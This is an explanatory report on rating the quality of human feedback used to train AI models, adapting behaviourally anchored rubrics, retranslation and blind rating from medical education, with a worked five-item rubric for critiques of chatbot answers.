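# Measuring the quality of human feedback in AI training with behavioural rubrics and blind ratings

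## What counts as human feedback, and how its quality can be rated

In AI training, human feedback is any judgement a person makes about a model's output that developers then use to change the model. The person might choose the better of two answers, score an answer, or write down what is wrong with it. Some of these judgements are much better than others, and developers usually check them by seeing whether several people agree. Medical educators have developed a more demanding check for the feedback that senior clinicians give to juniors. Trained raters score the feedback itself against a written guide to observable behaviour, ideally without knowing who gave it.

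### The forms feedback takes

*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of feedback on machine-generated text, defines feedback as a function that takes an input *x* and one or more outputs *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ and returns feedback *f*, which may be a number, an ordering of the outputs, or prose. The survey acknowledges that a single function cannot represent several people who give contradictory feedback on the same output.

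Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is a prime number. Answer A reads: "Yes. 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime." Answer B reads: "No, 91 is not prime." A feedback provider (the person whose judgement goes into training; AI papers mostly write "annotator", "labeller" or "rater") could respond to Answer A in any of these ways:

- a comparison: B is better than A;
- a score: 1 out of 5;
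- a written critique: "Wrong, 91 is 7 × 13. The check stopped at 5 and should have gone on to 7."

Providers can also edit the answer directly, or mark each error with its type and severity, as professional translators do.

Comparisons and scores usually go into a reward model, a second model that learns to score outputs as people would. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to maximise the predicted score. The language model therefore learns from predictions of human judgements, and if feedback providers make a mistake often enough, the reward model learns to predict that mistake too. The data sets are large. Over 6,400 people contributed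 to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of comparisons for training reward models, and each sample received three to five judgements.

Written critiques have other uses. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked more than 7,000 people for critiques of two to ten sentences. Each critique opened with one of a set of fixed phrases, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Other people then edited the answers to follow the critiques. The team used this material to train a critique model, which writes critiques of new answers, and an editing model, which revises the answers to follow them. Developers can also give a critique to the model that wrote the answer, ask for several revisions, and train the model on the most suitable ones.

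A score of 1 out of 5 could mean that an answer was false, insulting or in the wrong language. Fernandes and colleagues note that people find rankings easier to give than scores, but rankings don't explain what went wrong either. Critiques do, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *EnGRICH* that good ones are expensive to collect, so only a small fraction of preference data includes them.

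*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) deals with harder domains, such as diplomacy, moral philosophy and research on AI alignment, where answers need human critics because no program can verify them as it could for a question about primes. The few people able to judge these answers well have time for only a small share of what a model produces. Training therefore has to rely on few expert critiques, so a poor one presumably does more damage. In the paper's experiments, a stronger language model stood in for the expert, so the results are not evidence of how well people write critiques.

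### Two levels of judgement

The feedback provider judges the model's answer, and the quality rater judges that feedback. This distinction is easy to miss in the AI literature, where "rater" can mean either person and "rubric" nearly always means a list of criteria for answers. In *RubricBench* (2026), a typical example, two people chose between pairs of model answers and reached 92.0% accuracy using rubrics written by others. This result is about judging answers, since nobody in the experiment scored a piece of feedback.

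*Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (2024) clearly distinguishes giving feedback from rating it. Its instructions tell raters to stop writing feedback on a counsellor's replies and instead rate two existing sets of feedback. Raters judge how well each set separates good replies from those that need work, how well it selects points for improvement, and whether its style is friendly and professional. They rate each item on a five-step scale from "very poor" to "very good".

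The quality rater still has to read the underlying answer, because they can't tell whether a critique of the prime-number answer is right without seeing it. The risk is that the rater starts judging the answer instead of the feedback, and marks down any provider whose opinion of the answer differs from their own.

### Three meanings of "quality"

Feedback can be good because its judgement is correct, because it is useful to whoever must act on it, or because the person giving it behaves well. "Wrong" is a correct verdict on Answer A but doesn't much help anyone revising it. "Wrong, as any child could see: 91 is 7 × 13" is correct and useful, but rude. "Nice start, now try dividing by 11 as well" is courteous, but following it would leave the error in place.

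These qualities can also predict different outcomes in practice. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) describes a study in which a language model rated feedback to surgical trainees on six qualities. Timeliness was the best predictor of trainees changing what they were doing. Encouraging feedback was associated with trainees acknowledging it aloud, but not with any change in behaviour. These are associations, and surgical trainees are very different from language models, but the findings are reason enough not to treat warmth as a sign that feedback is useful.

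An annotator's courtesy makes no difference when their comparison goes straight into a reward model. It matters more when human editors have to work from written critiques, or when a critique model learns to write by imitating them and may pick up their tone. Peer review offers a precedent for treating conduct as part of feedback quality. For *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024), annotators marked individual sentences in reviews of scientific papers as deficient, and one ground for doing so was an overly subjective, emotional or offensive judgement.

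A quality rater can learn almost none of this from a bare preference label, the record that a provider chose B over A, unless there is a reference answer to check the choice against. Even then, one label is weak evidence, because a provider who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Li and colleagues make a related point about models that write a critique and then choose, which is that an unreliable critique can still end in the correct choice when there are only two possible outcomes. The same arithmetic applies to people. Asking a provider the same question twice adds some information about consistency, though a provider can be consistently wrong. Consistency does affect the data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

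A written reason gives the quality rater much more to assess. The rater can check each claim in it and ask whether a person revising the answer would know what to do. But the stated reason may not be the real one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort the justifications that annotators gave for their preferences. Of these, 90.1% mentioned matters close to the data set's own criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, while 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors that the paper classes as sycophantic. The paper takes this as a sign that its guidance to focus on substance worked. It may have, but people told to care about substance will tend to write about substance, whatever swayed them.

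Raters need a recording to judge tone of voice. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual model answers, annotators explained each choice aloud in 20 to 35 seconds, which would let a listener hear hesitation or contempt that a transcript loses. When feedback is a conversation, a rater needs video, or at least a transcript of both sides, to know whether the provider listened.

### The terms of the method

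A *behavioural rubric* is a scoring guide whose items describe things a rater can see or read in the feedback, such as "quotes the sentence that contains the error". "Shows insight" would not be a suitable item, because two raters who disagree about it may have nothing in the feedback to point to.

A *behavioural anchor* defines one point on a rating scale by describing or illustrating the behaviour that earns it. On a five-point scale for critiques, the anchor for 1 might be "gives a verdict without a reason", and the anchor for 5 might be "identifies the error, explains why it is an error, and proposes a correction".

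In a *blind rating*, the quality rater does not know facts that could bias the score, such as the provider's identity or training, or the date of the feedback. For *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), four teachers, each with at least seven years' experience, rated comments on learners' writing without being told where any comment came from, so source labels could not bias them for or against comments from the researchers' own systems.

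*Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences in the feedback:

reliability = real variance / (real variance + variance from raters and chance)

If the ratings of a hundred critiques have a variance of 4, and 3 of that comes from real differences between the critiques, reliability is 0.75. A rougher and more common check is how far two raters agree. In *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026), two of the authors rated samples of rock-climbing feedback. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.60 for how actionable the feedback was and 0.28 for how specific it was. The samples were tiny, 14 and 24, and most of the disagreements were by a single point. Even so, 0.28 is low for a quality that seems easy to recognise, especially as the raters had detailed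 descriptions and extensive examples.

*Validity* is how well the evidence supports treating a rating as a measure of what it is meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This annotator may give the same ratings month after month, and so look highly reliable, while measuring something other than what the developers intended. Repeating the test will never reveal this, so someone has to find out how the annotator understood the word.

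### Where anchored scales come from

The format comes from personnel psychology. In 1963 Patricia Smith and L. M. Kendall published a procedure for replacing scale points such as "good" and "average", which supervisors interpret differently, with examples of behaviour on the job. The procedure includes a check called retranslation, in which people who know the job receive the examples in mixed order and match each one to the quality they think it illustrates. The scale's developers discard any example that these people cannot agree on.

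Sprecher (1965) soon applied the idea to engineers in *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents*, and Zedeck, Jacobs and Kafry, in *Behavioral expectations*, had 95 undergraduates rate their instructors on scales of this type. In medical education, the scales were a response to the familiar complaint that observers' ratings are biased. *Integrating behavioral assessment in instructional design for competency-based medical education* lists the halo effect, in which a single good or bad observation influences every rating, as well as avoiding the ends of a scale and judging each learner against the previous one.

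Much of the medical work rates clinical performance. For example, Holland, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale (BARS) for assessing non-technical skills*, had experts score videos of medical students in simulated cases. The Debriefing Assessment for Simulation in Healthcare, described in *Localizing and Tailoring the Debriefing Assessment for Simulation in Healthcare*, applies the same format to the person giving the feedback. Raters score the person who leads the discussion after a simulation on six elements, each from 1 ("extremely ineffective/detrimental") to 7 ("extremely effective/outstanding"), with examples of effective and ineffective behaviour for every element. The Feedback Quality Instrument also assesses the person giving feedback. To develop it, Johnson, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *Development of the Feedback Quality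 Instrument*, started with items drawn from published research and expert consensus, then tested and refined them on videos of real feedback sessions in hospitals.

Anchors can also make ratings worse. In the experiment behind *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, 180 people rated videotaped lectures on scales whose anchors described behaviour that occurred on the tape but was untypical of the lecturer. The ratings moved towards the anchors, whether people read the scale before or after watching. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* reports a trial of an anchored scale outside the setting it was built for. Raters agreed with one another slightly more than on a plain numerical scale, but they were more lenient and distinguished less well between good and weak performers. The paper attributes this to the raters having had no part in building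 the scale and to some anchors not fitting. The same problems are likely if a scale built for hospitals is used to rate critiques of chatbot answers.

### How much of this has reached AI training

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv, for papers from 2024 on, found no study in which blind raters used a behavioural rubric to rate the quality of feedback from people who train AI models. The searches did not cover medical databases or the wider web, and AI companies may do such work without publishing it.

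AI projects mostly rely on agreement instead. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a data set of scored answers, at least two people reviewed each annotation, and the vendor removed work by annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The team also dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues kept the three critiques of each answer whose verdicts on helpfulness agreed most, after early inspection suggested that outliers tended to be mistaken. Because this filter uses only the verdict, a critique that opens with "mostly helpful", like the others, and then invents an error will pass, while a critique that identifies a fault the other four missed may be dropped. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators assessed each pair of creative-writing samples, and a language model then merged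 their comments, resolved conflicts and removed overly general remarks. This process improves the text but doesn't score the annotators.

The closest approach is that of Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They recruited 32 graduates, most with full-time annotation experience, to answer exam questions, critique pairs of those answers, and critique pairs of those critiques. The team assigned tasks at random across the three stages, so that every participant worked at more than one. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.29% for answers to 82.50% for critiques and 90.62% for critiques of critiques. These percentages measure how often participants reached the right answer to the exam question. Participants at the top level read the critiques and argued with them but did not score them, so the experiment does not measure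 how good any one critic was. The guidelines did require critiques to be relevant, organised, clear, coherent and objective, and gave good and bad examples. However, they define clarity only as concise expression without unnecessary complexity, so two careful readers could easily differ over whether a given critique is clear.

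## Writing a rubric of observable behaviours

People who design clinical feedback scales follow much the same steps. They decide what the scores are for, collect descriptions of good feedback, and rewrite each description as a behaviour a rater can observe. Experts review the list, and the designers write anchors for the points on the scale. A few raters then try the draft on real feedback, and the designers revise whatever confused the raters.

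### Purpose and first draft

The purpose of the feedback determines which behaviours count as good. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, wrote a rubric for comments on students' short answers in introductory programming. One of its five criteria rewards comments that don't reveal the correct answer, because the student is about to try the question again. A critique meant to repair a model's answer should usually include the correction, so applying this rubric unchanged would penalise critiques for doing what they should.

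A rubric's purpose also affects how many points its scale needs. In *Direct Observation of Clinical Skills Feedback Scale*, Halman, Dudek and colleagues (2016) wanted to identify supervisors who consistently fall below an acceptable standard and offer them training. They did not need to separate good supervisors from excellent ones, so three points were enough.

Designers can gather the elements of good feedback from the literature, experienced people, or both. For EFeCT, a tool for scoring written comments on doctors' assessment forms, a librarian's search returned 5,101 records. The team took its list of characteristics from 89 of the articles, according to *Development of and Preliminary Validity Evidence for the EFeCT Feedback Scoring Tool* (2022). Halman and colleagues used two panels of eight medical educators. Panellists each listed features of effective feedback on their own, took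 turns sharing them until nobody had anything new to add, and then ranked the results anonymously. The first panel produced 17 features. The second drew up its own list, saw the first panel's, and settled on 12.

The people to ask about critiques of model answers would include the editors who use them to revise the answers. An editor can say which critiques made revision easy and which led them to look for an error that wasn't there.

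Lists like these include many qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as "constructive" and "appropriate for the trainee" among the 12 features. Johnson and colleagues, who developed the Feedback Quality Instrument, say each item should describe a single observable behaviour, in words that raters understand the same way without further explanation, and should make sense at every point of the scale. "Constructive" could become "says what to change to fix the error". "Thorough" could become "names every error on the reference list", if such a list exists.

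The record also affects what a rater can observe. The EFeCT team removed every element about the conversation between teacher and learner, since its raters would have only the written comment. Halman and colleagues dropped "timely" as redundant because their scale is for use immediately after a supervisor gives face-to-face feedback on directly observed work.

### Expert review and retranslation

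Reviewers can vote on whether each item is essential. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, use a formula for such votes that C. H. Lawshe published in 1975, the content validity ratio:

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

Here *N* is the number of experts and *n* is the number who call the item essential. If nine out of ten experts call it essential, the ratio is 0.8. If five do, it is 0, and if two do, it is −0.6.

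A high ratio doesn't prove that the experts understand the item the same way. All ten might call "gives evidence" essential while half are thinking of sources and half of reasoning. Smith and Kendall's retranslation step can detect such differences. It is named after a translators' check in which a second person translates a text back into its original language to see whether the meaning stayed the same.

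In the rating version, one group writes examples of good, middling and poor behaviour for each quality. A second group, who know the work but didn't write the examples, then match each shuffled example to a quality. The designers keep an example only if enough people match it to the quality it was written for. If most of the examples for a quality are matched to other qualities, that quality is too vague and the designers drop it. In the full procedure, judges then score how good or bad the behaviour in each remaining example is. The designers discard examples whose scores vary widely and place each of the others on the scale at its average score.

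Suppose ten experienced critics sort snippets from critiques of model answers by the quality each snippet shows. The snippet "The treaty dates from 1648, not 1658" gets six votes for "locates the fault" and four for "offers a workable correction", because it does both. If the designers require eight votes out of ten, they drop the snippet. If many snippets split this way, the designers should either describe the two qualities more sharply or merge them. The same snippets would have divided the quality raters later, and finding this out takes less work before anyone has scored a thousand critiques.

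Retranslation shows only that people can tell the qualities apart. A group could sort examples of "long" and "polite" perfectly even if neither quality made a critique more useful. Retranslation also requires a second group of people with relevant experience, which may be why designers skip it. Halman and colleagues don't describe this step. Their lead investigator wrote the anchors, then amended them in response to the group's comments.

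### Checklists, anchored scales and overall scores

A checklist records whether a behaviour is present. EFeCT is a checklist of five questions worth one point each. It is quick to use, and the team designed it for support staff and students as well as doctors. In a pilot, four team members scored 50 comments, discussed every disagreement and rewrote the instructions. Their agreement rose from 0.82 on those comments to 0.94 on the next 50, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise may have come from the discussion rather than the new instructions, since the same four people scored both batches.

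The drawback of a checklist is that it doesn't record how fully a critic meets each item. A critic who writes "I'm fairly sure this is wrong, I read it somewhere" could get the same tick for evidence as one who shows the calculation.

An anchored scale can record how well something was done, if the anchors are good. The scale in *Using deliberate practice framework to assess the quality of feedback* has three items for rating feedback to students learning clinical skills: the task (what the student did well), the gap (what fell short) and the action (what to do next). Each item is scored from 0 to 3, and most scores have a sample comment. On the action item, "Read more around your cases" scores 2 because the advice is general. To score 3, the teacher has to name an article, a technique to practise and a patient on whom the student will try it.

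The examples make this scale easy to learn, but two of them clash with its purpose. "You did great" illustrates a 1 for the task, and "Great job" illustrates a 1 for the action, although it contains no plan. A teacher who says only "Great job" could therefore score two points out of nine. The anchors for the gap item cover both how clearly the teacher identifies the shortcoming and how much help the teacher offers with it, so a rater who hears a precise diagnosis but no suggestion has no obvious score to give.

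Halman and colleagues use a three-point scale: 1 (not done), 2 (attempted, with room for improvement) and 3 (successfully done). Early raters found 2 and 3 hard to tell apart, so the team added examples of behaviour to many of the items. The team had avoided labels such as "unsatisfactory" from the start, partly because a junior doctor may find it hard to say that about a senior one. Feedback providers who rate one another's critiques could be just as reluctant.

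A single overall score is the quickest option, and it may lose less information than one would expect. When 53 people used the nine-item scale on six videos, each item's scores correlated above 0.80 with the total. Halman and colleagues conceded that a shorter scale or one overall rating might be enough, but they kept all nine items because a supervisor can't do much with a single number. The high correlations are also partly due to the videos, which were fictional re-enactments chosen to include clearly good and clearly poor feedback. A supervisor portrayed as giving poor feedback tends to do badly on every item, so the items might correlate less in ordinary practice.

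Item scores with anchors seem worth the extra effort for critiques that will guide training, because developers need to know what a provider is doing wrong. Raters can also give an overall score as a check. If they keep giving high item scores to critiques they consider poor overall, the rubric probably lacks an item.

### Developing the Feedback Quality Instrument

Johnson and colleagues followed most of these steps to develop the Feedback Quality Instrument, then tested it in a large trial on real feedback. They searched more than 170 articles from health professions education, general education, business and psychology for things educators do that had some evidence of helping learners, and rewrote each one as an observable behaviour. A panel of experts then refined the list to a provisional set of 25 behaviours using the Delphi method, in which people comment separately over several rounds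 and see the group's responses in between.

*Educators’ behaviours during feedback in authentic clinical practice settings* (Johnson, Keating and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the list, which is worded concretely. One item requires the educator to describe in neutral language what the learner did and what followed from it. Another requires the educator to check that the learner understands the plan by asking them to summarise it in their own words.

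Senior clinicians in a large Australian hospital network then filmed their own feedback sessions on phones and computers. The team collected 36 usable videos of 34 educators: 26 doctors, four nurses and four physiotherapists. The six raters were health professionals with senior roles in education or educational research. They scored each behaviour 0 if they did not see it, 1 if the educator did it somewhat, and 2 if the educator did it consistently.

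A pilot on three videos revealed problems with two items. One credited the educator for offering to discuss the performance as soon as practicable. The team dropped it because the offer comes before the feedback session starts, so a recording of the session can't show it. The other credited the educator for acknowledging the learner's emotions, and the raters didn't know how to score it when a learner showed none. They agreed to award a 2 whenever the session stayed calm throughout, on the assumption that the educator must have been reading the learner's cues. However, this rule also gives full marks to an educator whose learner happened to be in a good mood.

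Four raters scored all 36 videos, and two others scored fewer because they ran short of time, giving 174 sets of ratings. Total scores ranged from 5.7 to 34.2 out of a possible 48. Johnson and colleagues used the ratings and the raters' notes in three ways.

The raters reported trouble with eight items. Some overlapped, some were ambiguous, some applied only to certain sessions, and some did not work with all three scores.

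The team also fitted a Rasch model, which estimates each educator's skill, each item's difficulty and each rater's severity on one common scale, then uses these estimates to predict each rater's scores. An item misfits when the actual scores differ too much from the predictions, for instance because skilled educators often miss it while weaker ones get credit. Seven items misfitted. The worst concerned whether the educator described how the discussion would run, and others concerned encouraging dialogue, explaining the target performance, and keeping to a few important issues. An item about the right behaviour can still misfit if raters interpret its wording differently or if the behaviour is too rare to judge.

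The middle score, "done somewhat", also fit poorly because it could mean that the educator did something half-heartedly throughout, or did it well but only once. On the revised scale, raters judge how consistently the educator did each thing across the session, and the middle score is "done sometimes".

Finally, the team used factor analysis to look for groups of items whose scores rose and fell together. It found five groups, but one, psychological safety, contained only two items. The team wrote more items for this group, drawing on a separate study of how educators in the videos had made it safe for learners to admit difficulties. It also merged overlapping items and simplified the wording of others.

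The finished instrument again has 25 items, in five domains:

- set the scene
- analyse performance
- plan improvements
- foster learner agency
- foster psychological safety

The revisions came after the ratings, so the 174 sets and the separation reliability of 0.95 computed from them apply to the provisional version. Johnson and colleagues call their data set the smallest acceptable for this kind of analysis, and they planned to test the final items on a larger sample.

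### Behaviours that suit written critiques

Most of "analyse performance" also applies to critiques of model answers. Educators earn credit on its items for pointing to a specific instance, explaining why it matters, and comparing what the learner did with what the learner should have done. The core of "plan improvements" applies too, since a critic can say what to change, but checking that the learner has understood the plan makes sense only in a conversation.

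"Set the scene" and "foster learner agency" mostly don't apply to AI training. A junior doctor might benefit from assessing their own performance before an educator gives feedback, but a critic who writes three sentences about a chatbot's answer has no learner to involve. Psychological safety matters only when a person receives the feedback, such as a human editor or a trainee critic. A developer worried that a critique model will pick up its trainers' rudeness could still add an item on tone.

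One behaviour that clinical educators recommend may do harm in AI training. The 12 features behind Halman and colleagues' scale include keeping to a manageable number of points, so as not to overwhelm the trainee. But a critique used to correct an answer should mention every error that needs correcting. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a project in which people critique a model's video captions and the model revises them in response. The team requires critiques to be accurate (no invented information), complete (every error identified) and constructive (an explanation of how to fix each error). To test how much each property matters, the team had language models degrade good human critiques, one property at a time.

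The rubric needs a separate item for invented errors, because a critic can find a real error and invent another in the same critique. Chen and colleagues summarise an experiment by Balse and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 explained the errors in 30 faulty student programs. Two instructors found that 28 of the explanations identified at least one real error, and that 15 contained at least one incorrect statement. A rubric that only gave credit for finding errors would have passed nearly all of them. A model wrote these explanations, and people may invent errors more or less often.

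### An illustrative rubric with five items

The rubric below is an untested illustration of how these choices apply to written critiques of model answers. Each item is worth 0, 1 or 2 points.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locates the fault | Misses the main fault | Points to the right part of the answer or names the right kind of fault, but not both | Identifies the words or step at fault and what is wrong with them |
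| Gives evidence | Only asserts the fault | Gives a reason too general to check | Gives a fact, source or calculation that a reader can check and that supports the claim |
| States its importance | Says nothing about how much the fault matters | Calls it serious or minor without naming a consequence | Names a consequence for the user or the task |
| Offers a workable correction | Offers none, or one that would leave the fault in place | Gives a direction and leaves the reviser to work out the change | Says what to change, and the change would remove the fault |
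| Alleges no false fault | States as fact a fault that the answer does not have | Raises a false fault only as a possibility | Alleges only real faults |

The anchors are based on scales for similar tasks. *RPCBench* (2026) has a 0-to-2 scale for whether a language model has recognised why a request can't be met as it stands, with 1 for an explanation related to the real problem but incomplete or imprecise. For corrections, *RbtAct* (2026) has a five-point scale for peer-review comments. "Improve experiments" earns a 1, and a 5 requires a short plan with steps, places in the paper, and the outcome that would settle the matter. *ActReview* (2026) uses similar criteria for suggestions to authors: what to revise, where, how, and for what purpose.

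Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether honey is all right for an eight-month-old with a cough. The chatbot answers: "Yes. Half a teaspoon of honey at bedtime often soothes a cough. Offer plenty of milk as well, and call a doctor if the cough gets worse." This answer is dangerous because honey can cause infant botulism, a rare but serious illness, in babies under a year old. Two people write critiques of the answer.

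- Critique A: "NHS advice is to give no honey before a baby's first birthday. Change 'Yes' to 'No' and delete the sentence about honey."
- Critique B: "Seriously irresponsible. The advice about honey has no source, and the answer never tells the parent when to call a doctor. It needs to be more careful."

The third row of scores below belongs to a provider who wrote only "Looks fine to me."

| Critique | Locates | Evidence | Importance | Correction | No false fault | Total |
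|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "Looks fine to me." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A reviser who followed Critique A would fix the answer, although a quick reader might mistake the problem for a technicality. Critique B sounds more alarmed but is much less useful, because a reviser could follow it by adding a source and a few cautious phrases and still leave the honey in. Its complaint about calling a doctor is also false, as the answer's last sentence shows. A stricter rater might give B a 0 for locating the fault, because the missing source isn't what makes the advice dangerous. A pilot should reveal disagreements like this one, and the designers can settle them by adding an example to the anchor.

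Critique B and "Looks fine to me" have the same total, but the first writer needs to stop inventing faults and the second needs to start looking for real ones. The last item also has a weakness, because it lets "Looks fine to me" earn two points without saying anything specific. The rubric for student peer feedback in *Exposía* (2026) avoids this by deducting a point when a reviewer overlooks an important detail and so raises an unnecessary criticism. A reviewer who makes no such mistake gets 0.

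Raters would need a few more rules before they could use the five items:

- A subject expert lists the answer's real faults in advance, so that raters who know nothing about infant botulism can still recognise the main one. Experts miss things too, and a rater who meets a plausible fault that is not on the list should send it back to the expert before scoring it as false.
- If an answer has no real fault, the rater scores only the evidence and false-fault items. Otherwise a provider who correctly approves a good answer would look like a poor critic. The raters of the clinical videos faced the same problem with learners who showed no emotion.
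- If an answer has several faults, the first four scores refer to the most serious one. The rater separately counts how many of the listed faults the critique mentions, because the five items don't cover completeness.

### How rubrics fail

Aich and colleagues propose RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric failures. They built it for rubrics that score model answers, but the descriptions also fit rubrics for feedback. An earlier version has eight failure modes, listed here with invented examples from rubrics for critiques.

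| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example in a rubric for critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A word of judgement has no anchor | "The critique is insightful" |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements share one score | "Accurate, clear and polite: 10 points" |
| Ungrounded | Raters lack the answer key or procedure they need | "All the critic's facts are true", with no reference to check them against |
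| Misaligned or rigid | The item demands something the task does not need | "Cites two academic papers" |
| Missing criteria | No item covers an essential requirement | Nothing about false faults |
| Hackable | Padding earns full marks | "Lists at least five faults" |
| Low signal | Good and bad critiques score alike | "Responds to the answer" |
| Redundant | Two items reward the same thing | "Is specific" and "avoids vagueness" |

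The newer version has nine modes. It lists misaligned and rigid items separately, drops the "low signal" mode, and adds "miscalibrated weighting", in which less important items carry more of the points.

Some of these rubric flaws are easy to confuse with sound design. For example, the first two items of the five-item rubric depend on each other, because critics can't give evidence for a fault they haven't found. But the items aren't redundant in the RIFT sense, since a critic may find a fault and give no evidence for it, and raters learn something from each score. An item is redundant if removing it changes only the distribution of points and not what the rubric evaluates.

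The items in a rubric may not deserve equal weight. In the five-item rubric, a critique loses two points for inventing a fault and two for not saying how important a real fault is, though an invented fault can spoil a correct answer. Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential requirements. Five expert personas that GPT-5.5 invented for each task decided what was essential, so the count depends on a model's opinion of the experts' work, but the risk of poor weighting is still plausible. A designer could ask real experts to rank the items, or disqualify any critique that scores 0 for false faults, whatever its total.

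A language model may be unreliable at checking a draft rubric for all this. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each damaged copy, or to say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, and it identified the fault in none of the 60 copies that lacked a means of verification. A statistical classifier using measurements of each rubric reached 75.0% on the damaged copies, but it could compare each copy with the undamaged original, which someone with a first draft doesn't have.

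Having a model write the rubric looks even riskier. For *RubricBench*, pairs of annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. People using these rubrics chose the better of two model answers with 92.0% accuracy. With rubrics that Gemini had written, the same people reached only 61.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83.0% with the human rubrics to 54.0% with the ones it had written.

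A neatly written rubric can still favour the wrong answer. In one case, a user asked what their savings would be, giving a sum and a period of 30 years but no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The generated rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% and penalised the one that asked. In RIFT's terms, the generated rubric lacked an essential criterion and required something that the task could not support.

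The human experiment was small, with two people and 100 pairs, and the benchmark's designers had selected pairs in which the worse answer was likely to mislead. The drop might be smaller on ordinary pairs, and newer models may write better rubrics. The experiment also used rubrics for model answers, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about rubrics for critiques. But the evaluators were experienced and did well with good criteria, and their own judgement did not make up for bad ones.

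## Recording feedback and blinding the raters

Raters can score only recorded behaviour, but records also contain details that could bias the raters, such as a name, a date or a familiar voice. Researchers have to remove these details and keep everything the raters need to score the behaviour.

### Choosing the record

| Record | What raters can judge from it | What they can't judge | When it is enough |
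|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Words, tone, timing, gestures, where people look | Anything out of shot or before the recording starts | For items on attention, body language or pointing at a screen |
| Audio | Words, tone, pauses, interruptions | Gestures, facial expressions | For most items about how a conversation went |
| Transcript | Words, and who said them | Tone, hesitation | For items about content, such as evidence and corrections |
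| Written critique | The text that an editor or a critique model will receive | How long the provider took, what they checked, what they deleted | For nearly all items about critiques |

Video records the most detail, but it also shows raters the provider's face, which is hard to hide. A sensible rule is to use the record that reveals least about the provider but still lets raters score every item. The five-item rubric for critiques needs only text, even if the provider dictated the critique. If an item asks whether the provider checked a source, raters need a screen recording or a log of the pages the provider opened.

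For *Feedback in formative OSCEs*, Junod Perron, Louis-Simonet and colleagues (2016) made audio recordings of feedback at the medical school in Geneva. Supervisors gave this feedback to students after consultations with simulated patients in practice examinations. In one format, the supervisor watched the consultation live and gave 15 minutes of feedback straight afterwards. In the other, supervisor and student met a week later for a 40-minute session, which included watching a video of the consultation. The team calls the second format "video-based" because of how supervisors watched the students, but it recorded the feedback itself on audio in both formats.

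The team randomly chose 48 sessions, two in each format for each of the 12 supervisors who had worked in both. They used a 21-item scale. Seven items counted the topics discussed, and the other 14 scored, from 0 to 5, how the supervisor ran the session. In the video-based format, supervisors raised more points about communication (11.29 per session against 7.71) and scored higher for prompting students to assess themselves (4.00 against 3.17). Two of the authors scored the 14 items. Their agreement was 0.89, but they calculated it from only a tenth of the sessions, or about five recordings.

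The video-based sessions also contained almost twice as much talk (26.2 minutes against 13.5), so supervisors had more time to raise points of any kind. Junod Perron and colleagues adjusted for length and concluded that the differences remained, but their adjusted figures are hard to follow. The gap in points about communication shrinks from 3.58 to 1.05, with a standard error of 2.01, yet the p-value stays at 0.002. An estimate half the size of its standard error would normally not be evidence of a difference. The paper doesn't mention blinding, which would have been difficult with audio because two people who have just watched a video together tend to talk about it.

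### Sampling, consent and the effect of being recorded

The quality of a critique depends on the task as well as the provider, so raters need several critiques from each provider, on answers that vary in subject and difficulty and include some with no faults. The team should draw these critiques at random, because providers who choose their own will probably send their best. To compare providers, the team should also give them some tasks in common. Otherwise a provider who happened to get easy answers will look like the better critic. The hospital videos used to develop the Feedback Quality Instrument included only one session for nearly every educator, so they showed very little about how an individual educator's feedback varies from day to day.

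The team needs separate consent to grade feedback providers, because letting a developer train a model on their critiques doesn't mean they have agreed to be graded. They should know who will see the record, how long the team will keep it, and whether the scores could affect their pay or future work. When feedback is given in conversation, the person receiving it has to agree too. Screen recordings can capture private messages, and users' prompts may contain medical or other personal details that the team should remove before raters see them. The team should also report how many people refused, since those who expect poor scores may be the most likely to refuse.

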